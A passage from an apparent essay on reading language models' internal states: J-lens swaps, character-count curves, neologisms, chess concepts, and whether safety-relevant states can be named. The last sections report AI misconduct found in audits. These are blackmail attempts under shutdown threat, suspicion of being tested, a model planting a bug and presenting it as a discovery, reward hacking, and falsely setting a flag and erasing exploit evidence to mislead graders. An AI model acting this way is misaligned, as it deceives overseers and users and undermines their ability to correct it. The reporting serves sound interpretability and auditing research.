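Grant and colleagues also found evidence that π0.5 stores its goal and the details of its movement in different places. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler, then added one direction to an early layer of the VLM. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 6 for a random direction and 139 for the real instruction. A word readout has a reasonable chance of identifying this kind of goal.

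The action module behaved differently. The researchers recorded its states during one task and inserted them while the robot faced another scene. In simulation, π0.5 followed the recorded task's movements 99.6% of the time. SmolVLA did so only 52% of the time and GR00T N1.5 only 57%, close to the 46 to 50% that random directions produced in π0.5. The result is therefore specific to some models.

Researchers recorded the internal states of π0.5 while it controlled a real UR10e arm in two tasks, putting a soft toy into a bowl and stacking blocks. Inserting the block-stacking states made the arm stack blocks in 26 of 26 attempts, even though it was instructed to move the toy. Inserting the toy-moving states when the instruction was to stack blocks made the arm move the toy in 18 of 26 attempts. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without the inserted states, the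 arm never switched tasks.

The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the old position, where it closed on nothing or picked up the wrong block if one was there. With the normal instruction and no inserted states, the robot reached for the object's new position. The word "grasp" would have correctly described the plan in both cases.

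## Information a model uses without putting it into words

In π0.5, the hidden states that sent the arm to the object's old position encoded a place that no single word describes. Language models also use information that doesn't appear in a word readout. Researchers can study such information more precisely with text, because they can swap one word for another inside the model and predict how its answer should change. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the J-lens.

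### Exchanging two words inside a model

If Claude Sonnet 4.5 works out "spider" before it says how many legs a web-spinning animal has, then putting "ant" in its place should change the answer from 8 to 6. To test this, the researchers write the hidden state as

h = a × (spider direction) + b × (ant direction) + rest

and exchange the two amounts:

new h = b × (spider direction) + a × (ant direction) + rest.

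The rest of the state is at right angles to both directions and stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the spider direction is (1, 0, 0), the ant direction is (0, 1, 0) and the state is (5, 1, 7). The swap turns the state into (1, 5, 7). In a real model, the word directions overlap, so the researchers must solve for a and b together. They make the swap at every token position in a band of layers and let the model continue.

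After the swap, Sonnet 4.5 answered 6. The researchers tried 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate word like this one. The answer changed to fit the new word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The model seems to use the animal before it has the number, because swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers. If the spider direction contained a bit of "8", so that the swap exchanged the answers directly, both swaps would take effect at the same depth.

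A successful swap is good evidence that the model uses a word's direction, but a failed one doesn't show that it ignores the concept. In another experiment, the researchers used 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, and swapped the word each question was about. The answer followed the swap in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 with countries but none of the 48 with number words, which were only weakly present in the J-lens readout before the swap. The model may calculate with small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match its number tokens.

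### Most of the effect from a small part of the state

These swaps leave open whether another part of the hidden state would work just as well. To find out, the researchers first made a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They recorded the hidden state just before the model replied to "Tell me about soccer", for example, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a combination of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up, and

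share in J-space = ‖J-space part‖² / ‖concept vector‖².

The median share was only 6 to 7%, in line with J-space's share of at most 10% in whole hidden states.

The researchers then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. They tried to replace its choice with a different item, using either the J-space parts of the two concept vectors or the remainders, scaled to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space parts, 5% with the remainders, and 88% with plain J-lens directions.

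Even the 5% depended on J-space, because later layers used the remainder to write the new concept into J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values throughout the model, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

The scaling makes the comparison somewhat artificial, because the remainder is typically almost four times as long as the J-space part. But when the researchers repeated their planted-thought experiment with each part, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

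The difference was smaller for hidden steps in reasoning. The researchers made vectors for unspoken intermediate words, such as "China", from prompts that implied them in different ways. Swapping the J-space part, which made up 10 to 15% of the variance, changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, or 6% when the J-space amounts were held fixed. So the remainder can contain information about the intermediate step, but the model mostly has to convert it into J-space content before reasoning with it.

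Anthropic invited outside responses to these results, including *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In it, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that the J-lens looks for directions that affect the model's output, so we should expect these directions to be unusually influential. This objection is strongest for the 59% result, because that test measures whether the model names a word, and weaker for the reasoning test, where the model never says the swapped word. Butlin and his co-authors also regard the wide range of effects as a real discovery that the definition of the J-lens does not guarantee.

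### Variance is not importance

A share of variance measures how much of the variation in a state lies along certain directions. It does not take into account how strongly the model responds to them. Suppose a state has two numbers, x, which is either 1 or −1, and y, which is either 10 or −10. Then x accounts for

1² / (1² + 10²) ≈ 1%

of the variance. If the next layer calculates 5x + 0.01y, however, x moves the result up or down by 5 and y moves it by only 0.1. The number with 1% of the variance has nearly all the effect.

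In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, a feed-forward block responds up to about ten times as strongly to a J-lens direction as to a random direction of the same length. J-space can therefore have a large effect on the output even though it accounts for little of the variance.

Variance doesn't measure meaning either. A yes-or-no fact is the same fact whether the model encodes it with large numbers or small ones. A large variation may encode something specific, such as the tense of a verb, or something no later layer uses. The other 90% of the variance is therefore not 90% of the model's information. Some of it encodes concepts with ordinary names, such as "photosynthesis", that are too long for a single token.

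### Writing in Spanish without using "Spanish"

A word can appear in a readout and affect some tasks but not others. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages that never named their own language, followed by different tasks. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the J-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Original result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
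| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

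Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question changed to match the swap in nearly every trial, but the swap had little effect on the last two tasks. The language's name still appeared in the readout about equally often in every task. "Spanish" correctly described the passage, but it didn't explain why the model kept writing in Spanish.

The swap was applied only to the question, though, not to the passage's hidden states. When continuing the text, the model could still get the language from the Spanish words, or perhaps from J-space content at their positions. This experiment therefore can't show that J-space plays no role anywhere in the continuation.

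### Counting characters without a number

In a second case, the word is missing from the readout altogether. To break lines at a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. Sonnet 4.5 did this correctly in nearly every trial on 11 passages, with essentially no numbers in its J-lens readout.

In one passage, the researchers swapped all the counts in the forties with the corresponding counts in the sixties, this time at every position. The model still broke the line at the same place. But when they asked it how long the lines were, number words or digits appeared at 20 positions, and the model answered "46" before the swap and "65" after it. When they asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never had to output one. The swap changed its answer from "F" to "S".

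The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks, because exchanging "forty" and "sixty" hardly changes the state if the amounts for both are close to zero. The better evidence is that the model breaks lines correctly when the J-lens shows no number, so it must be using the count in a form that the J-lens doesn't show. The count can be put into words exactly, as "forty-six", and the model does this when the question requires it.

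A model can also use grammatical information without putting it into words. In one passage where the next word had to be an adjective, the model correctly continued with "unacceptable", but "adjective" didn't appear in the readout. When the researchers asked the model for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" and related words appeared in the readout at three positions while the model read the same passage.

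Conversely, a word can appear in the readout that doesn't describe the text. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the J-lens readout. They also trained a probe to distinguish the two languages and removed its J-space component. The instruction barely changed this probe's output, while real Python code changed it a lot. The model could therefore represent the imagined language in J-space while still representing the actual one elsewhere.

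### The count as a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found one form that such a count can take. They gave an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, prose with lines of different widths, and averaged its hidden states after the second layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, a bit like a spring, rather than a straight line or a separate direction for each count. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between the averages.

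The researchers explain the curve as a compromise. A single dimension leaves too little room to keep nearby counts apart, while 150 separate directions would take up too much space. A curve in six dimensions keeps the counts in order and makes them easier to distinguish than a single dimension would. The model's features along the curve respond to overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widen as the count grows.

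A linear probe would not have revealed this shape, even though it predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 after the first layer. A probe can find one direction that predicts the count well even when the representation is curved, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses only that direction.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the dimensions that contain it made predictions of line breaks much worse but had little effect on other tokens. They then took a line that had reached 42 characters and changed its count to a new value c:

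new state = old state − average state at 42 + average state at c.

Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter where the model broke the line.

To decide when to break a line, the model also represents the total line width on a curve. Some attention heads rotate one of the two curves to line up with the other at a certain offset, so the inner product between a count and a width is large when the line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters are left, and the model compares this estimate with the length of the next word. It can do all this without a number word. But the curve was found in one Claude model and the J-lens showed no numbers in a different one, Sonnet 4.5, so the count in Sonnet 4.5 may have a different shape.

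Curves like this can be used to train a model. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added a small set of trainable weights to Llama-3.1-8B and used them to pull its character counts towards a cleaner spiral. They never trained the model on where to break lines, but its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

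Todd's team also studied questions such as "What month is four months after June?" For these, the model represents numbers on several circles, with

position of n = (cos(2πn / T), sin(2πn / T)),

where T is 2, 5, 10 or 20, for example. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 6 and 16 share a position. Training only the circles for the month and the number of months to add raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as ordinary training. But when the researchers copied just the improved circles into the original model, accuracy reached only 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. The training had therefore changed something important outside the circles, even though its target was only the circles.

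Bassi and Tomar's *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* examines how three open models represent bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. It found one-dimensional curves for quantities that the model could work out locally from the tokens' identities. Quantities that required combining several positions or extracting meaning had more complicated representations, some with no coherent shape. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares position features with machine-written descriptions of them and finds that even simple features can be hard to describe automatically.

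### What the model can do with J-space suppressed

The swaps target one concept at a time. To see what depends on J-space more generally, *Verbalizable Representations* removes the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers. It keeps the direction for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal doesn't simply prevent the model from saying its answer. The strongest version covers the most layers.

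Even this version left Sonnet 4.5 almost as good as before at multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a text, judging sentiment and judging whether sentences are acceptable. But the model fell well below the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5 on trivia questions, multi-step reasoning, analogies, translation, summarisation, writing sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it doesn't have to hold an intermediate result in J-space once it has written it down.

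The researchers describe this as a difference between automatic and flexible processing. But the five tasks that survived also let the model choose a label or use something already in the prompt, while most of the others require it to produce its own answer. Knowledge questions survived when the model had options to choose from, but not when it had to recall the answer without them. So some of the damage may be to the model's ability to find words rather than to its reasoning. The protection for likely next tokens only partly addresses this, because a model may also need words it won't say until later.

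The intervention also doesn't remove all of J-space. It removes ten directions, but about 15 others are typically active, and a task the model can still do may depend on some of them. On ordinary text, the model usually predicted the same next word after the removal. When it didn't, it often still continued the text fluently but missed something about the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist.

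### Bookkeeping or computation?

One interpretation is that everything outside J-space is bookkeeping. Sparse autoencoders give this some support, because the researchers found that at most about 15% of the features in a layer aligned sharply with a few J-lens directions, not counting features that mainly predict the next token. Weakly aligned features included one for the variable in a countdown loop and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. A model needs such features to write correctly, but they would add little to an explanation of its reasoning.

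Dehaene and Naccache similarly compare the missing character counts with routine processing in the brain, which people can't normally report. But a routine task can still involve a lot of computation. To break a line, the model has to track the character count, infer the line width, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

In another example, Sonnet 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the intermediate results 21 and 42 appear in J-space, followed by 49. Swapping the direction for "doubled" with the one for "tripled" changes the answer to 70, so the model uses the "doubled" direction to multiply. But swapping 4 or 17 for another number has almost no effect, and 21 seems to enter J-space already computed. The researchers conclude that the first addition happens outside J-space. This is less certain than the conclusion about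 "doubled", because swapping small numbers also fails when the model represents them in other directions. Still, when the researchers traced the calculation through the model, most of the influence on the answer came from parts without a word label.

The bookkeeping interpretation therefore seems too narrow. It fits many individual features, but a model can combine these features into calculations that determine its output. The best examples so far are fairly small, such as counting characters or adding two numbers. They don't show that a model can carry out a long, flexible plan without J-space, and the damage to multi-step reasoning is evidence against that for the tasks tested.

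### From text to other modalities

These experiments mainly used text, so their percentages may not apply to image patches, sounds or robot movements. In the closest robotics parallel, swapping "left" and "right" in G0.5 changed the written plan but never switched the reach to the other arm. In the closest image parallel, Zou and Marttinen strengthened a depth direction but did not test how much of its effect came from the part that words can describe.

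A direct test would split that depth direction into a J-space part and a remainder, as the researchers did with concepts such as soccer. Shifting each part by the same amount would show which one changes the model's answer about distance. In a robot model, the same test could measure how far the arm reaches. The results for the answer and the reach might differ, because a robot can need a precise distance even when the only distance word in its plan is "near".

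As another test, Dehaene and Naccache propose showing a multimodal model the same image at increasing contrast, to check whether words appear suddenly in J-space at some threshold while earlier layers respond gradually. The J-lens researchers suggest that words may have a special role in language models because words are all these models can output. If so, they expect that a language model able to generate images could develop a visual form of J-space as well.

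## New words and descriptions without words

A word readout that lists single tokens may return only "near" where English could give an exact distance. So some of what these readouts leave out can be said in English but has no single token in the model's vocabulary, while other things may be hard to express in any language.

"Prompt injection" is a familiar phrase but has no token of its own. A chess program may recognise a pattern that players could learn but have never named. The exact path of a gripper takes too many numbers to specify in a short description. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds a more worrying possibility, "alien concepts", which a model uses but nobody can translate into terms people understand. According to the paper, interpretability rests on the conjecture that there are no important alien concepts.

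### Reading whole phrases

The J-lens has one direction per token, so names longer than one token appear only in pieces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that if the lens shows "photo", a reader can't tell whether the model is representing photoperiodism or something else. Computing a direction for a phrase the same way is difficult because the probability of saying "hole" depends on whether the model has already said "black". Averaging the directions of the pieces doesn't solve the problem, since "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same average.

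*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore proposes a "template lens". The researchers took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each, stopping just before the word would appear. They averaged the hidden states at the ends of a word's passages and computed

template = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (average state for the word − average for all words),

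where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The inverse plays down directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway. The template is thus the direction that best separates texts about to continue with "photosynthesis", for example, from other texts.

On a prompt that implied photosynthesis, the J-lens's closest result was "phot", while the template lens ranked the whole word near the top. Across 126 reasoning prompts, the J-lens performed much worse as the hidden word's length increased from one token to four, while the template lens performed about equally well at each length. Swapping the template lens's Tchaikovsky and Beethoven directions also changed the answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the directions for the first fragments of their names did not. However, the template lens sometimes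 skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and it ranks a few irrelevant words high almost everywhere. It also can only return phrases from a list made in advance.

Concept Lens, the method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, does without a fixed list. It takes high-ranking fragments such as "black" from the J-lens and lets the model complete each one, given the prompt. Each candidate then goes into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and continues with a neutral sentence about Paris. The hidden states over that sentence, minus their usual average, give a direction v for the candidate. Apart from a factor that is the same for all candidates,

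score = cosine similarity of norm(J v) and norm(J h),

where h is the state under study and J is the J-lens matrix.

To check that v preserves a concept, the researchers split single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and compared the resulting direction with the J-lens directions of 500 whole words. The original word ranked first in at least 98% of cases, compared with at most 67% when they used the fragments' own directions.

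Concept Lens ranked the right concept in its top ten for 36.6% of 2,400 prompts that only hinted at the concept, averaged over five models, or 54.5% when it used the R-lens. The template lens did so for 21.7%, mostly because its list contained only a quarter of the right answers, even after the researchers tripled it to 38,400 entries. When they added the right answer to every method's candidates, the averages were 89% for Concept Lens with the J-lens and 74% for the template lens. Much of the difference therefore comes from finding candidates, and less from scoring them.

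The prompt is a possible confound, since its text alone could lead the model to "black hole". To control for this, the researchers kept the candidates fixed and changed only the hidden state, which sharply changed the ranking. They also replaced one concept's direction with another's. The answer that fits the new concept reached the top ten in 28 to 61% of trials, compared with 2 to 5% when the replacement was a random direction.

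Phrases can also express some of the relations that a list of words leaves out. The oracle lens in *Verbalizable Representations* uses one model trained to propose phrases and another trained to turn them into template-like directions, whose weighted sum should rebuild the hidden state. On code with a bug, its phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which shows how the actions and the keys are related, as separate entries for "delete", "keys" and "iterating" would not. But the lens returns an unordered set of phrases, which together rebuilt only 31% of the (rescaled) variance. With a red square and a blue circle, the phrase "red square" would show which shape is red, but the lens might not produce that phrase.

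### The argument for coining words

Longer phrases can't help if people have no name for a concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should then coin a word. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a concept both seem to share, such as positive sentiment, will differ between them. Calling the machine's version "sentiment" encourages researchers to see the human concept in it. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what it means.

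They also think that words help keep explanations at a useful level of detail. People stop using a word that is too specific, such as one for the exact position of the chairs around a table, and a word that applies to everything is uninformative. A successful word falls between these extremes, and people can combine it with the words they already have.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue for new words, but largely concede that a longer description can always replace one. They answer that life without the word "house" would be cumbersome, and that nobody could then form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for convenience, which matters a great deal when people have to reason with a concept. But it doesn't depend on anything being impossible to say, so it supports a weaker claim than the paper's title, "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary".

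### Training a new word into a model

Researchers can give a model a new word by adding one vector to its table of input words and freezing everything else. They train the vector on prompts containing the word until the model is more likely to give responses that fit the word's intended meaning. One such word made Gemma's responses more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the ordinary model picked 5 or 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number, compared with 69% for ten uniformly random guesses. Gemma's chance rose steeply when the prompt included the new word.

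Another word was meant to convey a concept from the machine to people. The researchers trained it on pairs of Gemma's own responses, one it had scored highly and one it had scored poorly. Responses requested to be "extremely" this word scored an average of 3.8 out of 5, while those requested to be "extremely not" this word averaged 3.2. The negated version produced a refusal when the request was for a tiramisu recipe, which is informative because refusals were often the responses Gemma scored lowest.

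Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked a model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven properties of a response in Gemma-3-4B, put twelve questions about each word to the model, and had a stronger model summarise the answers as an instruction. They also asked for synonyms. To test these descriptions, they put each one into the prompt in place of the new word and measured

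share of gap closed = (result − normal behaviour) / (training examples − normal behaviour).

| Property | New word | Summarised description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

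Most of the descriptions work about as well as the words. That doesn't prove that the model has learned what its words mean, because its answers can also display the property they describe. A summariser given twelve very short answers could infer "short" from their length alone. The researchers suspect that something similar happened with "like".

Gemma itself produced the odd synonym "lack" for the new word meaning a single-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the gap to a single sentence. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, but a person asked for a lack answer might also write less, so the claim needs a comparison with people.

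A new word adds little for these properties, which all have ordinary English names. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained words for short answers and for answers suited to children in Mistral 7B. The word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and a plain instruction closed 94.8%. For children's answers, the word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. When they used both words in one prompt, the effect of the children's word fell to 23.4%, which counts against the argument that new words combine like old ones.

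Hewitt and colleagues had more success when they trained three words jointly. One stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. English has no everyday word for this. The trained word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained examples instead. But a person can use the word to request such answers without learning what makes them more probable.

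*Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a word on definitions of a concept and finds that asserting the word for hallucination increases hallucination, while negating the word reduces it. *Skill Neologisms* extends the approach to words that each carry a skill. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares a trained token with the English name of a reckless trait. In models that had not been fine-tuned, the English name multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over a matched alternative by at least 55. The trained token multiplied them by about 2 to 5 in Qwen and had no effect in Gemma. Researchers can therefore give a token a clear label even when it means very little to the model.

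Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, also acknowledges that nobody has worked out when models can describe the words they learn. Tasks that depend less on particular words may be harder for models.

### Chess concepts that people learned without names

The best evidence that people can learn a concept from a machine comes from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts as directions in its hidden states. They compared positions along a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with positions along a worse one, and searched for a direction v such that

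v · (state on the better line) ≥ v · (state on the worse line)

at each step. A direction found this way could be noise, or something every chess player knows. The researchers therefore kept only concepts that passed two tests. An earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked the concept had to be able to learn it from example positions, and the direction had to fit hidden states from AlphaZero's games better than states from human games.

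They then taught the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship in classical or blitz chess. The players first solved positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied further positions together with AlphaZero's choices, and finally solved new positions. All four did better on the final positions than on the first ones.

Only four players took part, and all of them received the teaching. Some of their improvement could have come from practice, or from learning that the answer tends to be a move a human would reject. A group that practised on the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's choices would help separate these explanations. Still, the players were among the strongest in the world, and the researchers had selected the positions using only AlphaZero's internal states.

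Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim use the study to support their argument for new words, but I think it supports only half of that argument. It is good evidence that machines have concepts that people lack but can learn. However, the grandmasters learned these concepts from examples, without a new word for each one. A name might help them discuss a concept afterwards, but the study did not test this.

### Examples, features, numbers and plots

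Language can express quantities, but only at length. One word from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15 bits of information. One OpenVLA movement takes 56 bits, so even an ideal code would need four words for it, and nearly 190 for a sequence of fifty movements. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each rounded to one of just 16 levels, would need about 1,100 words. Some of those numbers may not matter to the model, but nobody knows in advance which ones to leave out.

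Researchers can describe a direction in a model's hidden states without words by finding the images or sounds that score highest along it and letting people look or listen. Ten recordings with the same rasp in the voice convey the sound better than the word "hoarse" does. But the top examples alone don't show which of their shared properties leads to the high scores, so it helps to include medium and low scorers, and near misses such as green carpet for a direction that seems to stand for grass. If someone then labels the pictures "grass", people who read only the label miss whatever else the pictures show.

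The directions often come from a sparse autoencoder, which learns to approximate each hidden state as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The vectors b, d₁, d₂ and so on are the same for every input, and the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on are zero or positive. Training reduces

‖h − approximation‖² + λ (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …),

and the second term pushes most of the amounts to zero. J-space also describes a state as a sum of a few directions, but there each direction belongs to a token. Here the autoencoder learns them, so a feature can stand for something that has no name.

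Before a feature has a label, researchers can refer to it by a number, such as 4,071. They can measure it, find its strongest examples, or switch it off and see what the model does. *Verbalizable Representations* notes that saying what the feature stands for takes a further step, in which a person or another model describes the examples. The resulting label has all the weaknesses of a description by example. Sparse features also suit some kinds of content better than others. For instance, labels for separate features would not reveal the curve on which Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters.

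A probe can return a number, such as 3.2 metres. Its output needs no label because a researcher has already decided to measure distance and collected labelled examples. A probe therefore can't reveal a quantity that nobody thought to measure.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could accurately recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, although it had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different model, which plays at grandmaster level. They could recover concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% from deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. That may be right, but the model could also have discarded these concepts after using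 them, or stored them in a form the probes couldn't read. The drop in accuracy shows that the human concepts became harder to find, but it doesn't show what replaced them.

Plots can show patterns that a single number can't, such as the curve of character counts. Projecting the average states into two or three dimensions shows whether neighbouring values lie close together, whether the values form a line or a circle, and where they bunch up. It also discards the remaining dimensions, some of which the model may use. To interpret the shape, someone has to already know the right variable, such as character count or month, and colour the points by it.

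### Can anyone check a new word?

Naming the spiral would help only if people could tell whether the name was being used correctly. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a similar worry in his argument against a private language. As *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains the argument, a word has meaning only if people who share a practice could in principle check whether someone is using it correctly.

In the experiments by Park and colleagues, the model sometimes answered questions about the word for children's answers with invented words, "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". It explained the second as making things simple and easy to understand. That sounds plausible, but "poornessily" has no established use to check the explanation against. The researchers suspect that the invented words were failed attempts to produce the trained word.

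Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that a word succeeds if it lets people communicate something useful, for instance by controlling what the model does. Anyone can check this, but the test is loose because "lack" passes a test of sentence length, and so would any word that shortened answers for another reason, such as rudeness. A stricter test would measure several properties, including some that the word shouldn't affect.

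*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) makes a related argument about two AI systems that develop their own code. It holds that the pair forms a small community and that success at their shared task is the public criterion Wittgenstein asked for. Such success may show that the code has meaning for the two systems, but it doesn't help a person understand their messages, because the systems can succeed without anyone else knowing what the code means.

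A better test is whether people can use the new concept. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation can misrepresent how a model reached its conclusion. It proposes testing whether people taught by an AI can then solve problems or make predictions that they couldn't before. The grandmasters took a test of this kind. The evidence from Go is less direct. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human players improved after the program AlphaGo introduced unconventional moves, but they learned from whole games, not from identified concepts.

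Strong chess and Go programs can evaluate whether a move is good, but nothing comparable exists for feature 4,071 in a vision-language model. Researchers could instead show people a set of examples, then ask them to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new pictures and how the model's answer will change when someone switches the feature off. People who can do both have learned something about the feature and its role, whether or not they have a word for it. A proposed name is good if it lets others make the same predictions without seeing the examples.

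## Can the features that matter for safety be named?

A chess concept without a name does little harm. An unnamed concept is more worrying if it leads a model to deceive its users or drive a car into something. Developers already use word readouts to audit models before release, and it is easy to take a readout without alarming words as good news. There is a simple argument against doing so:

1. Some internal states make a model more likely to cause harm.
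2. A word readout reveals such a state only if the state lies near word directions and a reader recognises the words as a warning.
3. Some risky states don't meet this condition.

It follows that a clean readout, meaning one without alarming words, does not show that a model is safe.

The argument is valid, and one example is enough to make the third premise true. But the conclusion is fairly weak, because a clean readout could still be good evidence of safety if such states were rare. What matters in practice is how many risky states escape. (For natural language autoencoders, the second premise needs a small change, since the describer only has to be able to express the state in a sentence.)

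### Alarming words in J-lens audits

Much of the evidence against the third premise comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed a company's email and learned that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens returned "leverage", "scandal" and the start of "blackmail" as the model read the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read the shutdown announcement.

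The readout also contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model suspected a test. To see whether this suspicion affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 such words and word fragments, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of its 180 runs, and the modified model in 13. In most of its other runs, the modified model still refused on ethical grounds.

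However, the unmodified model wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs. The removal cut this to 3%, so it may have worked partly by keeping words like "fake" out of the model's written reasoning. Removing equally active but unrelated words would have been a useful control.

In other transcripts, the words appeared before the text gave any sign of deception. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The J-lens returned "panic" where the plan changed and "fake" at the word "add".

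The researchers also examined two models that other teams had trained to misbehave. The first had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary requests, such as writing a credit card validator, the lens showed words like "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's response, but essentially none in a comparison model. These words were already common after the model had trained on documents describing the cheats, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. At that stage, the lens may have detected the subject of the documents rather than an intention to cheat.

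The second model's hidden objective was to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, but never appeared in the comparison model's readout. The logit lens showed neither word. The two words would have given a clue to an auditor who knew nothing about the objective.

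### Audits with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken suspicion of being tested in 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. They described 50 random hidden states from each response and counted a transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. In ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Two of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

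Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed the prompts to look more like real use. The measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations they rewrote. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something about the model's suspicion, but they don't measure how common that suspicion is. In the blackmail evaluation, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than the model's own writing did. Sampling only 50 states from a long response explains some of this. But even the descriptions of states right next to a written remark about being tested didn't mention a test, although the thought was present and could be put into words.

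Anthropic has also used autoencoders on unreleased models. During training, Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule against using macros and then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. In the descriptions, this was a way to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing mention similar findings from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, where the descriptions included a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In another case they cite, Mythos Preview removed the evidence of an exploit it had written, which was described as an attempt to avoid detection. This case is less impressive because a describer could have inferred the motive just from what the text was about.

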